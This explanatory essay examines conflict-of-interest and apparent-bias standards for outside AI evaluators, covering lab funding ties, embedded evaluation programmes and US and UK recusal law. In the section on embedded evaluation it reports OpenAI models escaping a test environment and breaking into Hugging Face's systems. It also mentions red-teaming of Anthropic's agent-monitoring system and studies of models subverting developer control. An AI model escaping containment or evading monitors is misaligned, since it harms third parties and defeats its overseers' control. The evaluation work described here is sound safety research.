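# Conflict of interest and appearance-of-bias standards for third-party AI evaluators

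## Outside evaluators of AI models and their ties to the labs

Companies that develop advanced AI models ("labs") increasingly ask outside organisations and people, called external evaluators, to test those models and review how the company manages their risks. Evaluators who attack a model or its safeguards to find failures are called red-teamers. Many evaluators have a stake in the lab they assess. Some receive money from the lab, some have friends on its staff, and nearly all need its permission to access an unreleased model. Such a stake creates a conflict of interest, in which a secondary interest, such as money or friendship, could distort a judgement that someone has a duty to make well. Courts and financial auditing have long-standing rules on conflicts of interest, but the rules for AI evaluation, a much younger field, are still being developed.

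### What evaluators do and who relies on them

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body whose members are labs, sorts outside assessments by purpose. An evaluator may confirm the lab's own work by rerunning its tests, checking that a test measures what the lab thinks it measures, or following the argument from the results to the claim that the model is safe. An evaluator may also use its own methods, such as red-teaming, to see whether the lab's conclusion holds up. Or the lab may bring in outsiders because it lacks people or expertise, such as biologists for a test on pathogens. This last role is close to ordinary contract work, and an outsider who does it and later vouches for the lab's results is partly assessing their own work.

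Labs use outside evaluators' findings when they decide whether to release a model. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all provide for external evaluation, though with qualifiers such as "as appropriate" and "when available and feasible" (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). Regulators also rely on outside evaluators. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, and an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. Journalists and legislators have few other ways to learn what happens inside a lab. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit evaluator, reported that AI was markedly speeding up model development at Anthropic. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI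 safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the report alarmed people in the field, some of whom were already calling for new regulation.

An engagement usually begins when a lab gives an outside evaluator access to a model. Most evaluators have worked through an API, which lets them send prompts and read the model's answers without entering the lab's own systems. The lab provides a checkpoint, a version of the model saved at some point in its training, and sometimes a variant without the usual safeguards. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), until recently the checkpoint was often the final one and the tests ran shortly before public release. Access also comes with secrecy requirements. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality; at the strictest,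 only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they use codenames.

The evaluator then runs its tests and drafts its findings, and the lab reads the draft. Many agreements give the lab a redaction right, which lets it remove material before publication. The evaluator publishes the results in its own report, or the lab includes them in its system card, a document released with a new model that describes the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long-running autonomous work, deception, planning laboratory biology and offensive hacking.

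For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to the summary in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. Other engagements rely mainly on documents. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR examined part of an Anthropic risk report, using passages omitted from the public version, and wrote: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." An evaluator working on a lab's terms can evidently still reach an unwelcome verdict, though one such verdict does not show how many others an evaluator softened or never reached.

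### Four kinds of evaluator

Some outside evaluators are non-profits, such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). Others are commercial. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, leads Accenture's evaluation work at Anthropic. Governments run their own institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Labs also contract individual specialists directly, often to red-team a model in their own subject. OpenAI opened a pool of such specialists, the Red Teaming Network, in 2023 and pays them for the projects they join.

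The field is small. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a handful of specialised private evaluators, often focused on particular risks, and a few government agencies. Its examples of private evaluators are METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular. A rule that disqualified everyone with any tie to a lab might therefore leave nobody competent to do the work.

With public funding, a government institute need not depend on fees from labs, but Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) stress in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that developers still decide who sees their models and in what form. They also found large differences among the institutes. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. Kenya's institute designed new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran a model. Adan and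 colleagues consider an evaluator independent only if it can exercise its own judgement, has the means to run and repeat its tests, and can keep operating over time.

### The ties

An evaluator can have a stake in a lab in at least seven ways.

- The lab pays a fee. Anthropic will pay Accenture for its evaluation work, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported. Other business between the two firms can matter as much as the fee. The blogger claudenews (2026), in *The awkward honesty of Anthropic paying its own evaluator*, notes that Accenture is already a customer for Anthropic's coding tool and a partner in deploying its models.
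- The lab gives free compute or model credits. Testing a large model is expensive, and labs often waive the bill. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies that have given it access and tokens, the units in which labs meter the use of a model. AVERI, a non-profit that audits labs, refuses cash from them and their executives but accepts credits from six companies, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Credits are a weaker footing than a grant: Adan and colleagues class them as giving the evaluator only partial control, because the provider can withdraw them.
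- The evaluator or its staff hold equity, so that a damaging report could cost them money directly.
- A donor to the evaluator holds shares in the lab. The evaluator gains nothing from the lab's success, but the person who funds it does. Anthropic announced in 2021 that Jaan Tallinn had led its first large funding round and that Dustin Moskovitz had joined it; both men are also major donors to AI safety work.
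- Staff used to work at the lab, or hope to. Old contracts can outlast the job. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post by two outsiders, estimated that more than 500 former OpenAI employees might have signed agreements not to criticise the company, or even to reveal that they had signed. Its list included people who had since moved into safety evaluation and AI policy. The count was an inference from employment histories, and it did not establish that any particular person had signed.
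- Evaluators and lab staff are friends, or share a social circle. METR has itself disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a shared research centre which also hosts lab staff. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes the disclosure and argues that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to step aside.
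- The evaluator needs the lab's consent to do its next piece of work. No money has to change hands for this to bite. Adan and colleagues draw on earlier work by the researcher Meredith Whittaker, who argued that people who depend on industry infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might cost them access, even when nobody censors them.

An evaluator often has several of these ties at once. A non-profit that refuses all fees may still use a lab's tokens, employ the lab's former staff and hope for access to its next model.

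### How much of the testing is external

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, gives a first measure of how widespread the financial ties are. It matched each of the 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation behind it, and then matched that organisation to its funders. The labs themselves accounted for 68% of the evaluations, which leaves roughly 166 from outsiders, or a little over two per card.

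The same outside evaluators recur across different labs' cards, and in some cases a lab funds an evaluator that helps to assess its models. Funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and researchers found it significantly more concentrated than chance allocation would produce. A few funders therefore support much of the visible outside testing, so the question of donors' interests applies to the whole field as well as to individual evaluators.

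The study covered only what evaluators and funders disclose, and it did not count tests that a lab left out of its system card. Because it tracked funding, it also did not cover friendships or past jobs. It counted evaluations without measuring how much each one mattered, and a single outside test may have influenced a release decision more than ten internal ones.

### Evaluators inside the labs, autumn 2026

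In 2026, some outside evaluators began working inside the labs with access close to an employee's, an arrangement called embedded evaluation. METR tried it first in March, when one staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another outside research group, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved. In September, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei committed his company to ongoing embedded evaluation, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said his company would give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

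Anthropic's main embedded partner is METR. From 12 August to 29 October, METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR took no payment and used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly for data analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

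While that study was still running, on 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the six-member team has company hardware and desks, and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions, according to Boero (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it kept the power to require some redactions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic used a similar power on most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk.

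Anthropic named SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and Accenture as further evaluators. Accenture's work covers red-teaming, alignment assessments (tests of whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended) and tests of safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The arrangement is in tension with Anthropic's definition of independence, under which evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. Anthropic partly acknowledges this, saying that pooled or government funding would be better than paying Accenture directly.

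OpenAI's programme followed on 16 November, when the company named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their access is narrower than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

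Apollo Research has the largest team whose size is public, with six people working for four months. They are examining whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI gives them selected unreleased models and checkpoints, training data and monitoring records, and lets them talk to researchers. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo and OpenAI have also jointly tested OpenAI's methods for training against scheming (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026), so Apollo may now encounter techniques it helped to study.

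METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, by contrast, studies the internal workings of models and will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A possible sale would give an evaluator's owners a reason to please the lab even if they held none of its shares.

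Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has published the fullest terms. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site, from early December, reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Transluce staff may use a handful of models, at least one of them internal, and read the models' raw reasoning, but Transluce says this is not employee-like access. It may not publish anything about the internal-only models. It can ask OpenAI for more access, which OpenAI may grant or refuse, and it will publicly report what it asked for and what it got. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and workspace. The two intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027. OpenAI also approves each Transluce employee beforehand and may screen them for conflicts of interest, so it has a say in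 who is impartial enough to assess it.

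## Conflict of interest, actual bias and apparent bias

The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote the most influential definition of a conflict of interest in 1993, with medicine in mind. As Spevick (2003) quotes it in *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, a conflict of interest is a set of conditions in which professional judgement about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest". The primary interest is whatever the professional has a duty to serve, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. An evaluator's primary interest is an accurate account of the model, while secondary interests include a fee or a friend's good opinion.

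Most secondary interests are legitimate. In the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009), an Institute of Medicine committee built on Thompson's work and objected to such interests only when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision. The committee also explained that conflict rules concentrate on money because it is easier to count than friendship or ambition, and so easier to regulate fairly, though it is not necessarily more corrupting.

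The philosopher Michael Davis, who published a rival definition in 1982, puts more weight on judgement. Davis's later encyclopedia article, *Conflict of Interest*, defines a person as having a conflict when someone else justifiably relies on their judgement and they have an interest that tends to interfere with it. For Davis, a decision takes judgement when competent people can disagree about it without either being obviously wrong. Reading a gauge takes no judgement, and running a fixed benchmark with an automatic score takes little. Deciding how long to attack a safeguard before calling it sound takes a good deal, so the same shareholding is more worrying in a red-teamer than in someone who runs the benchmark. Davis also defines interests broadly, to include love, gratitude and a person's own earlier statements.

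On either definition, the conflict exists before the evaluator decides anything, and it exists even if they decide well. Saying that someone has a conflict therefore describes their situation, not their character. The Institute of Medicine committee noticed that doctors often take offence at the term, and that some institutions prefer softer phrases such as "relationships with industry", which hide the risk. Davis holds that having a conflict is not wrong, but that people can handle one wrongly. A person who ignores it is negligent, and a person who conceals it deceives those who rely on them. Even after full disclosure, the person's judgement remains less reliable than usual.

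Thompson's definition works only if people agree on which interest is primary. Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2025), in *Understanding “interests”*, doubt that anyone can rank these interests in advance, even in medicine. They cite an Australian fertility company whose code of conduct told its doctors that their primary responsibility was to the company and its shareholders. The same problem arises when a lab hires outsiders. A contractor who helps a lab debug its tests may have a duty to do their best work for the lab but no duty to the public. If the lab later presents that work as an independent check, readers will wrongly assume that the contractor had taken on a duty to the public.

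### What a conflict of interest is not

Actual bias is judgement that an interest or a prejudgement has distorted. It differs from partiality, which is a leaning in someone's mind. An evaluator who wants a lab to do well and still reports its failures in full is partial, but their findings are unbiased.

Apparent bias exists when circumstances would lead an informed and reasonable outsider to doubt a decision-maker's impartiality, whether or not the decision-maker is biased. Many codes of conduct obscure the difference between a conflict and bias by telling people to avoid "actual or perceived conflicts of interest". The Institute of Medicine committee objects that this phrase implies that a conflict is not real until the person gives in to it, at which point the problem is misconduct. It is clearer to say that the conflict is real from the start and the bias may be actual, apparent or absent.

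Institutional independence is a property of an organization and its arrangements. In a 1985 case about a judge's ties to the government, the Supreme Court of Canada described impartiality as a state of mind and independence as a matter of status. According to Beaudoin's *The Valente Case* (2015), the court looked for secure tenure, secure pay and control over the administration that affects a judge's work. An evaluation group can lack independence if a lab can cut off its access at will, even when its staff are entirely fair-minded. Institutional protections also don't guarantee that a group's staff are impartial.

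Evaluators also face conflicts between two duties. An evaluator who finds a dangerous flaw may owe the lab confidentiality and the public a warning. The choice is hard, but it is not a conflict of interest, because neither duty is a private advantage that the evaluator should set aside.

### Four evaluators

An evaluator who owns shares in a lab, tests its model, and reports exactly what a colleague without shares would have reported has a conflict of interest but no actual bias. There is still apparent bias, because an outsider who learned of the shares would have reason to doubt the report. The House of Lords faced a similar situation in 1852, when it set aside decrees made by the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, in a case about a canal company in which he held a substantial number of shares. It did so even though, as the Court of Appeal's *Locabail (UK) Ltd v Bayfield Properties Ltd* (1999)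 recounts, Lord Campbell said that no one could suppose the shares had influenced Cottenham "in the remotest degree".

The Institute of Medicine committee grades the seriousness of a conflict by how likely it is to sway the decision and how much harm would follow. Influence is more likely when the interest is large relative to a normal income, when the relationship is long and close, and when the person has more discretion. Harm grows with the number of people affected and shrinks if someone independent reviews the work. By these criteria, an evaluator who has their savings in the lab and alone decides whether a safeguard has passed has a much more serious conflict than one who owns a few shares and reruns a scripted test.

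An evaluator with no financial stake in any lab, no friends there and no past employment at one may still have decided, long before testing, that a particular company lies about safety. If this conviction leads them to score unclear results as failures, the report suffers from actual bias. A disclosure form that asks about fees, shares and past employers would not reveal it. Thompson's definition of a conflict of interest fits this case badly, since the evaluator gains little from the result. Davis's definition would cover it, as his own example is a biologist who tests a drug invented by an enemy. Kuehn (2015), in a taxonomy of bias in government agencies, lists conflicts of interest separately from personal animus and favouritism. Separating them seems better, because checking for animus requires reading what the evaluator has said and written rather than a financial declaration.

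A hidden conflict of interest can be serious without creating any appearance of bias. Suppose a manager at the lab has privately promised an evaluator a job, and only the two of them know. A rule based only on what outsiders noticed would clear this evaluator and catch an evaluator who honestly declared their shares, which rewards concealment. Courts partly avoid this problem by asking what a reasonable person who knew the facts would conclude, so the promise would count as soon as it came out. Until then, only a duty to disclose can help. Davis calls staying silent in such a case a betrayal of trust, because it lets people believe that a judgement is more reliable than it is.

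The last evaluator has no tie to any lab but has argued for years that advanced AI will probably cause a catastrophe, and is now testing a model for dangerous abilities. The lab may well doubt that this person will evaluate its model fairly. People disagree about whether the belief is a conflict of interest.

### Can a belief be a conflict of interest?

In *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, Bero and Grundy (2016) argue that a conflict of interest has three features: a person can in principle get rid of it, it pushes judgement in a consistent direction, and its effects can spread far beyond one individual. Industry money has all three. A researcher can sell shares, sponsored studies tend to favour the sponsor's product, and tobacco companies distorted a whole literature on second-hand smoke. Friendship also counts, because people predictably help their friends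 and can arrange not to judge them, though its effects rarely spread far. Training and convictions do not count, because a researcher cannot shed them and different people's convictions push judgement in different directions.

They also fear that rules excluding experts for their beliefs remove the wrong people. In the 2005 Scottish case *McTear v Imperial Tobacco*, the judge considered the company's well-paid experts less biased than unpaid experts who had spent their careers on the research. Bero and Grundy cite an analysis of advisory committees at the US Food and Drug Administration, which had removed some experts for "intellectual conflicts of interest". In every instance the decision then favoured industry, and the agency had never removed anyone for supporting a product. This suggests that officials notice a critic's opinions more readily than a supporter's, though it does not prove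 that the missing experts would have changed the outcomes.

Wiersma and colleagues disagree, arguing that beliefs and the desire for status strongly influence what people do, and that status and money are often entangled. They note that some writers think status matters more than money, but concede that researchers have studied these influences less than financial ones. *Beyond Money*, a 2020 paper, treats a doctor's conscientious objection to a treatment as a conflict of interests. Schwab (2019), in *Defining Conflicts of Interest in Terms of Judgment*, widens Davis's 1982 definition to cover threats to good judgement in the broadest sense. In AI, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) list political and ideological conflicts beside financial ones in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. They think disclosure and recusal can manage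 financial conflicts, but they have no settled remedy for the others, which are harder to identify and contain.

Bero and Grundy's point about direction is weaker than it looks. Anyone who has read an evaluator's essays can guess which way that evaluator leans, even if opinions cancel out across the profession. A few donors also fund much of the outside testing of AI, and if they prefer evaluators who share their outlook, that outlook will spread much as a sponsor's interests do. The broad definitions have a worse problem, though. Nearly everyone able to test a model for catastrophic abilities has formed some view of the risk, so a rule against holding views would in practice exclude only those who had published theirs.

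A narrower rule seems workable. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous in general loses little if one model turns out to be harmless, but someone who has publicly called that model dangerous will be embarrassed by the result. That person has a personal stake in the finding and can hand the test to a colleague. Bero and Grundy would still not call this a conflict of interest, because they exclude any interest that a person cannot give up and can only manage by stepping aside, but the stake still puts the finding at risk. For general outlooks, they recommend keeping people in place and choosing a panel with contrasting opinions, having each member write a statement of their views, and publishing a summary with the decision.

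### The argument for acting on appearances

Courts remove judges for apparent bias without proof that the judge was biased. The case for treating evaluators in the same way rests on four premises:

1. Outsiders can rarely prove that an evaluator was biased.
2. People seldom notice their own bias, so an evaluator's assurance settles little.
3. A finding is useful only if outsiders can trust it.
4. Stepping aside costs less than a biased finding that nobody detects.

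It would follow that an evaluator should step aside whenever an informed and reasonable outsider would doubt their impartiality, even if the evaluator has done nothing wrong.

Actual bias is hard to prove, even in court. The Court of Appeal explained in *Locabail* that litigants may not question a judge about what influenced the decision, so they need to show only a danger of bias. Bias is also hard to prove in research, which involves many small choices. The Institute of Medicine committee doubted that reviewing every one of them would reveal a researcher's motive. An AI evaluator makes similar choices about which prompts to try and which odd results to pursue.

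If anyone can download or query a model, a second team can repeat an evaluator's test. If it gets the same result, the first evaluator's motives and shares hardly matter. For an unreleased model, the second team needs the lab's permission, and repeating a test does not reveal which tests the first evaluator chose not to run. Time is also short. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading lab's releases at about two months, and they argue that a finding holds only for the version tested. They propose that companies pay into a common fund with a protected reserve for replication, which neither the funders nor the original evaluator could veto. Such a reserve, with guaranteed access to models, would remove much of the need to judge evaluators by their ties.

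The better-supported premise is that people often cannot tell when they are biased. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found evidence that people believed their own biased assessments. Honest people may also overcorrect. *Michael Davis' Commentary on "Taking a Position of Influence"* discusses an engineer who sits on a grant committee while applying for one of its grants. The engineer might mark rival proposals too harshly or too kindly, and could not tell which. An evaluator with friends at a lab could likewise be too kind or too harsh to the lab without knowing which.

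Even if people are poor judges of their own bias, appearances are not necessarily a better guide, because others can stage them. A summary of case law in Local Government Lawyer warns that some litigants know they can gain more by provoking a judge into seeming biased than by asking for an adjournment. A lab that disliked a rigorous evaluator could offer them a job and then complain about the offer. It could also make a dependent evaluator look independent by no longer paying them a fee while keeping control of their access. The answer is partly to rely on facts that are hard to manufacture, such as shareholdings and signed contracts, and partly to reject weak complaints. According to Maitland Chambers' summary of the ruling in *Locabail (UK) Ltd v (1) Bayfield Properties Ltd (1999)*, a judge is as wrong to yield to a frivolous objection as to ignore a sound one.

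Trust matters because people rely on evaluators for things they cannot check themselves. The ethicist Chris MacDonald told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that modern life depends on experts whom the rest of us have neither the knowledge nor the proximity to monitor. The Institute of Medicine committee says that people may not accept even valid research if financial interests are prominent in its background.

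Yet suspicion can be ill-informed, and the same committee warns that a loose idea of appearances invites accusations from "uninformed people or predisposed reporters". Lakin (2025), in *Making Moral Sense of the Law on Bias*, goes further and calls public perception a poor moral basis for confidence in the courts. Lakin thinks judges would earn more trust by consistently asking whether a decision-maker's conduct was actually unfair. Lakin also shows that judges can disagree about what the imagined outsider knows. In a 2011 case about a banking appeal board in Belize, the majority assumed this person would know the appointment rules, the oath of office and the small pool of candidates. Lord Brown, in dissent, objected that an ordinary person in the street would know none of it.

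Lakin's alternative suits judges, who hear evidence and give their reasons in public, better than it suits evaluators. Outsiders cannot assess whether a test was fair if the lab has redacted the evidence. Still, the objection shows that only informed suspicion should count. British Columbia's conflict law for legislators, which a witness quotes on openparliament.ca, recognises an apparent conflict only where "a reasonably well informed person could properly have" the perception. Outsiders cannot be well informed where confidentiality hides even which lab an evaluator is working for, so a fair appearance standard has to begin with disclosure of ties.

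The premise about what is lost by removing an evaluator is the least secure. Removal makes sense when the probability that a tie changes the finding, multiplied by the harm if people rely on the changed finding, is greater than the loss from removing the evaluator. Nobody can directly observe how a tie affects an evaluator's thinking, so that probability has to be estimated from experience with ties of that type. In a large court the loss is small, because another judge takes the case. Where few people are competent to run a test, removing an evaluator may mean that the test isn't run at all.

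A test by an evaluator with a conflict of interest can also be better than no test, particularly when readers know which result the conflict favors. If a shareholder reports that the lab's model is dangerous, the shares make the report more believable, but they would make a report that the model is safe much less believable. Similarly, the Institute of Medicine committee accepts that a hospital may let a scientist who holds the patent on a discovery help design the discovery's first trial if the trial would be less safe without them.

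Partial recusal also has limits. Davis points out that when the engineer leaves the room, everyone still remembers whose proposal they are considering. Similarly, in an evaluation group of ten, the colleagues who take over a test will know that the recused evaluator has a friend at the lab.

Stepping aside is only one way to respond to an appearance of bias. Davis also lists disclosure, which lets those who rely on the judgement seek a second opinion, and managing a conflict that remains. An evaluator can sell shares, so *C* is close to zero and the argument for ending the tie is strong. But nearly every evaluator depends on a lab's permission, so a replacement would have the same problem.

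## When a judge must step aside

Early English law required judges to step aside if they had a financial interest in the case, and for few other reasons. The jurist William Blackstone wrote in 1768 that the law would not "suppose a possibility of bias" once a judge had sworn to be impartial. A century earlier, a court had refused to presume that a judge would favour a brother-in-law. Justice Clarence Thomas recounts this history in a 2016 dissent published by FindLaw.

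Courts are still strict about money, but they now also remove judges from cases because of past jobs, loyalties and friendships. Stepping aside from a particular case is called recusal, and two kinds of rule can require it. Under automatic disqualification, a judge with a listed tie must step aside, and the court does not ask whether the tie would affect the decision. Under the informed observer test, the court asks what a reasonable person who knew the facts would conclude about the judge's impartiality.

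Federal judges in the United States are subject to a list of disqualifying ties, a general test for everything the list leaves out, and a constitutional minimum that also binds state courts.

### The list of disqualifying ties

The list is in section 455(b) of title 28 of the U.S. Code, which Congress rewrote in 1974. A judge must step aside in any of these situations:

- The judge has a personal bias or prejudice concerning a party, or personal knowledge of disputed facts.
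- The judge worked on the same dispute as a lawyer in private practice, or a colleague did so while the two practised together. The same applies if either of them has been a material witness.
- The judge took part in the case as counsel, adviser or material witness while in a government job, or expressed an opinion on its merits in that job.
- The judge knows that they, their spouse or a minor child living with them has a financial interest in a party or in the subject of the dispute, or any other interest that the outcome could substantially affect.
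- The judge, the judge's spouse, a close relative of either, or that relative's spouse is a party, a lawyer in the case, or an officer, director or trustee of a party. It is also enough if the judge knows that one of these people is likely to be a material witness or has an interest that the outcome could substantially affect.

Close relatives are those within the third degree, which takes in aunts and nephews but not first cousins.

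A financial interest means ownership "however small", so a judge with one share in a company cannot hear its case. Nobody has to estimate the judge's wealth or whether one share could sway the judge. Serving as a director, adviser or "other active participant in the affairs of a party" also counts, even if the judge owns nothing. But a judge may hold units in a mutual fund that owns the company's shares if the judge does not help manage the fund. Holding office in a charity does not give the judge a financial interest in the charity's investments. A depositor's interest in a mutual savings bank, or an owner's interest in government bonds, is disqualifying only if the case could substantially affect its value.

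Judges should keep track of their own finances and make a reasonable effort to learn about those of their spouse and any minor children living at home. If a judge discovers a shareholding after putting substantial time into a case, the judge can stay on the case once the judge or family member sells it, unless the outcome could have substantially affected the holding. The parties can waive an objection that rests only on the general test, but not a tie on the list.

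This list would give some surprising results if applied to AI evaluators. It would bar an evaluator who owned one Google share from testing a Google model, but not one whose pension fund owned thousands. It would disqualify a red-teamer from testing a lab's models if they advised the lab on another project, even if they owned no equity. Someone who had worked on a model's safeguards at the lab could not assess those safeguards, but the list would not bar them from assessing a later model they had not worked on. The list also does not mention friendship or the hope of a future job.

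### The general test and the judge who forgot

Section 455(a) covers what the list omits by requiring a judge to step aside from any proceeding "in which his impartiality might reasonably be questioned". Before 1974, a judge with a connection to a party had to withdraw only if sitting would be improper "in his opinion". Congress removed that reliance on the judge's own opinion in 1974. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Liteky et al. v. United States* (1994), the general test concerns the appearance of bias, whether or not the bias is real.

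An appearance of bias counts only if someone who knows the facts would see it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Iowa calls this person a reasonable and informed observer, and treats whether the judge is actually biased as irrelevant.

*Liljeberg v. Health Services Acquisition Corp.* (1988) is the leading U.S. Supreme Court case on what a judge must know. Judge Robert Collins was a trustee of Loyola University in Louisiana, which was negotiating to sell land to John Liljeberg for a hospital. The sale depended on Liljeberg's control of a state permit. On 12 November 1981, Collins attended a board meeting that approved reopening the negotiations. Eighteen days later, a company sued Liljeberg over who owned the corporation that held the permit. Collins tried the case without a jury and found for Liljeberg. The company learned of Collins's connection to Loyola ten months after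 losing its appeal.

A second judge found that Collins had not been aware of Loyola's interest during the trial. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that Collins had still broken the general rule, because a reasonable person who knew the facts would expect him to have known of the tie. If forgetting were an excuse, the losing party would have to prove what the judge remembered, which is about as hard as proving bias. Unlike the general rule, the list requires actual knowledge of a financial interest.

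The judgment against the company was already final, but the Court threw it out after weighing the risk of injustice to these parties, the risk that refusing relief would cause injustice in other cases, and the risk to public confidence in the courts. Eight days after entering judgment, Collins had read in board minutes about Loyola's interest but told nobody, even though the company still had time to ask for a new trial.

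The observer's knowledge can also count against recusal. In a 2002 case, a trial lawyers' association had mistakenly listed a judge as its president on a motion in a lawsuit similar to one the judge was hearing. The judge had already left that post and had no part in the association's brief. An appeals court ordered recusal anyway, but the U.S. Supreme Court found this inconsistent with *Liljeberg*. An informed observer would have known about the mistake, even though the motion would have made a casual reader suspicious.

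The same reasoning applies to donors. If a large donor to an evaluation group is well known to hold shares in a lab, the group could not answer an objection by showing that the staff member who ran the test did not know about the shares. The case would be different if nobody could have been expected to know about them.

When a rule combines a list with a general test, the list can narrow the test. In *Liteky*, the majority reasoned that the general test should not override limits that the list sets on purpose. Since the list stops at the third degree of kinship, a judge whose first cousin is a party does not have to withdraw for that reason alone. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four justices, thought this weakened the general test. People drafting rules for evaluators will face the same problem. If a policy forbids shareholdings above $10,000, an evaluator with $9,000 in shares will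 argue that the policy allows them, unless the policy states that the general test still applies below the threshold.

### Opinions formed while doing the job

*Liteky* arose from a protest at Fort Benning, a US military base, where the defendants spilled human blood on walls and other objects. The same judge had convicted one of them, a Catholic priest named Bourgeois, after a protest in 1983. The defendants said the judge had shown impatience and hostility at that earlier trial, for example by cutting short a closing argument and warning Bourgeois against making a political speech.

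The Court rejected the challenge. A judge who has heard the evidence may think very badly of a defendant, and forming such opinions is part of the job. The majority quoted Judge Jerome Frank, who had written, "Impartiality is not gullibility." Opinions based on what happened in court, including at an earlier trial, disqualify a judge only if they reveal favouritism or antagonism so deep that fair judgment is impossible.

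A judge's views are more suspect when they come from outside the courtroom, but their source alone does not determine whether the judge must step aside. The Court imagined a judge who first learns of an obscure religious sect during a long trial and comes to hate all its members. That judge would have to step aside even though the hatred began in court. A judge who has formed a view of the law through scholarly reading outside court may stay.

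Kennedy agreed with the result but thought the majority cared too much about where an opinion came from. His test was whether a fair-minded person could set the opinion aside. He cited an Oregon judge who had promised before a retrial that "the woman gets another verdict". Such a judge should withdraw even if the promise rests entirely on evidence from the first trial. *Judge Recusal*, a law journal note, likewise argues that a judge should withdraw if a detached, objective observer would have doubts, whatever the source of the apparent bias.

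Labs might complain that an evaluator who broke their last three safeguards and expects to break the fourth is biased. *Liteky* supports the reasonable reply that the evaluator formed this expectation by testing. If the expectation were disqualifying, labs could remove evaluators by failing their tests. But the Court was reluctant to treat adverse rulings as evidence of bias partly because litigants can appeal them. A lab or a member of the public who thinks an evaluator has misread a result often has nowhere to appeal, so an opinion that has become prejudice is less likely to be caught.

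### The constitutional minimum

The US Constitution guarantees due process of law, which includes a fair tribunal. For a long time, the Supreme Court applied this guarantee mainly to judges with money at stake, as in *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), and to certain cases of contempt of court. It left legislatures and professional codes to govern most other ties. *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009) extended the guarantee to a judge who owed an election victory partly to a litigant.

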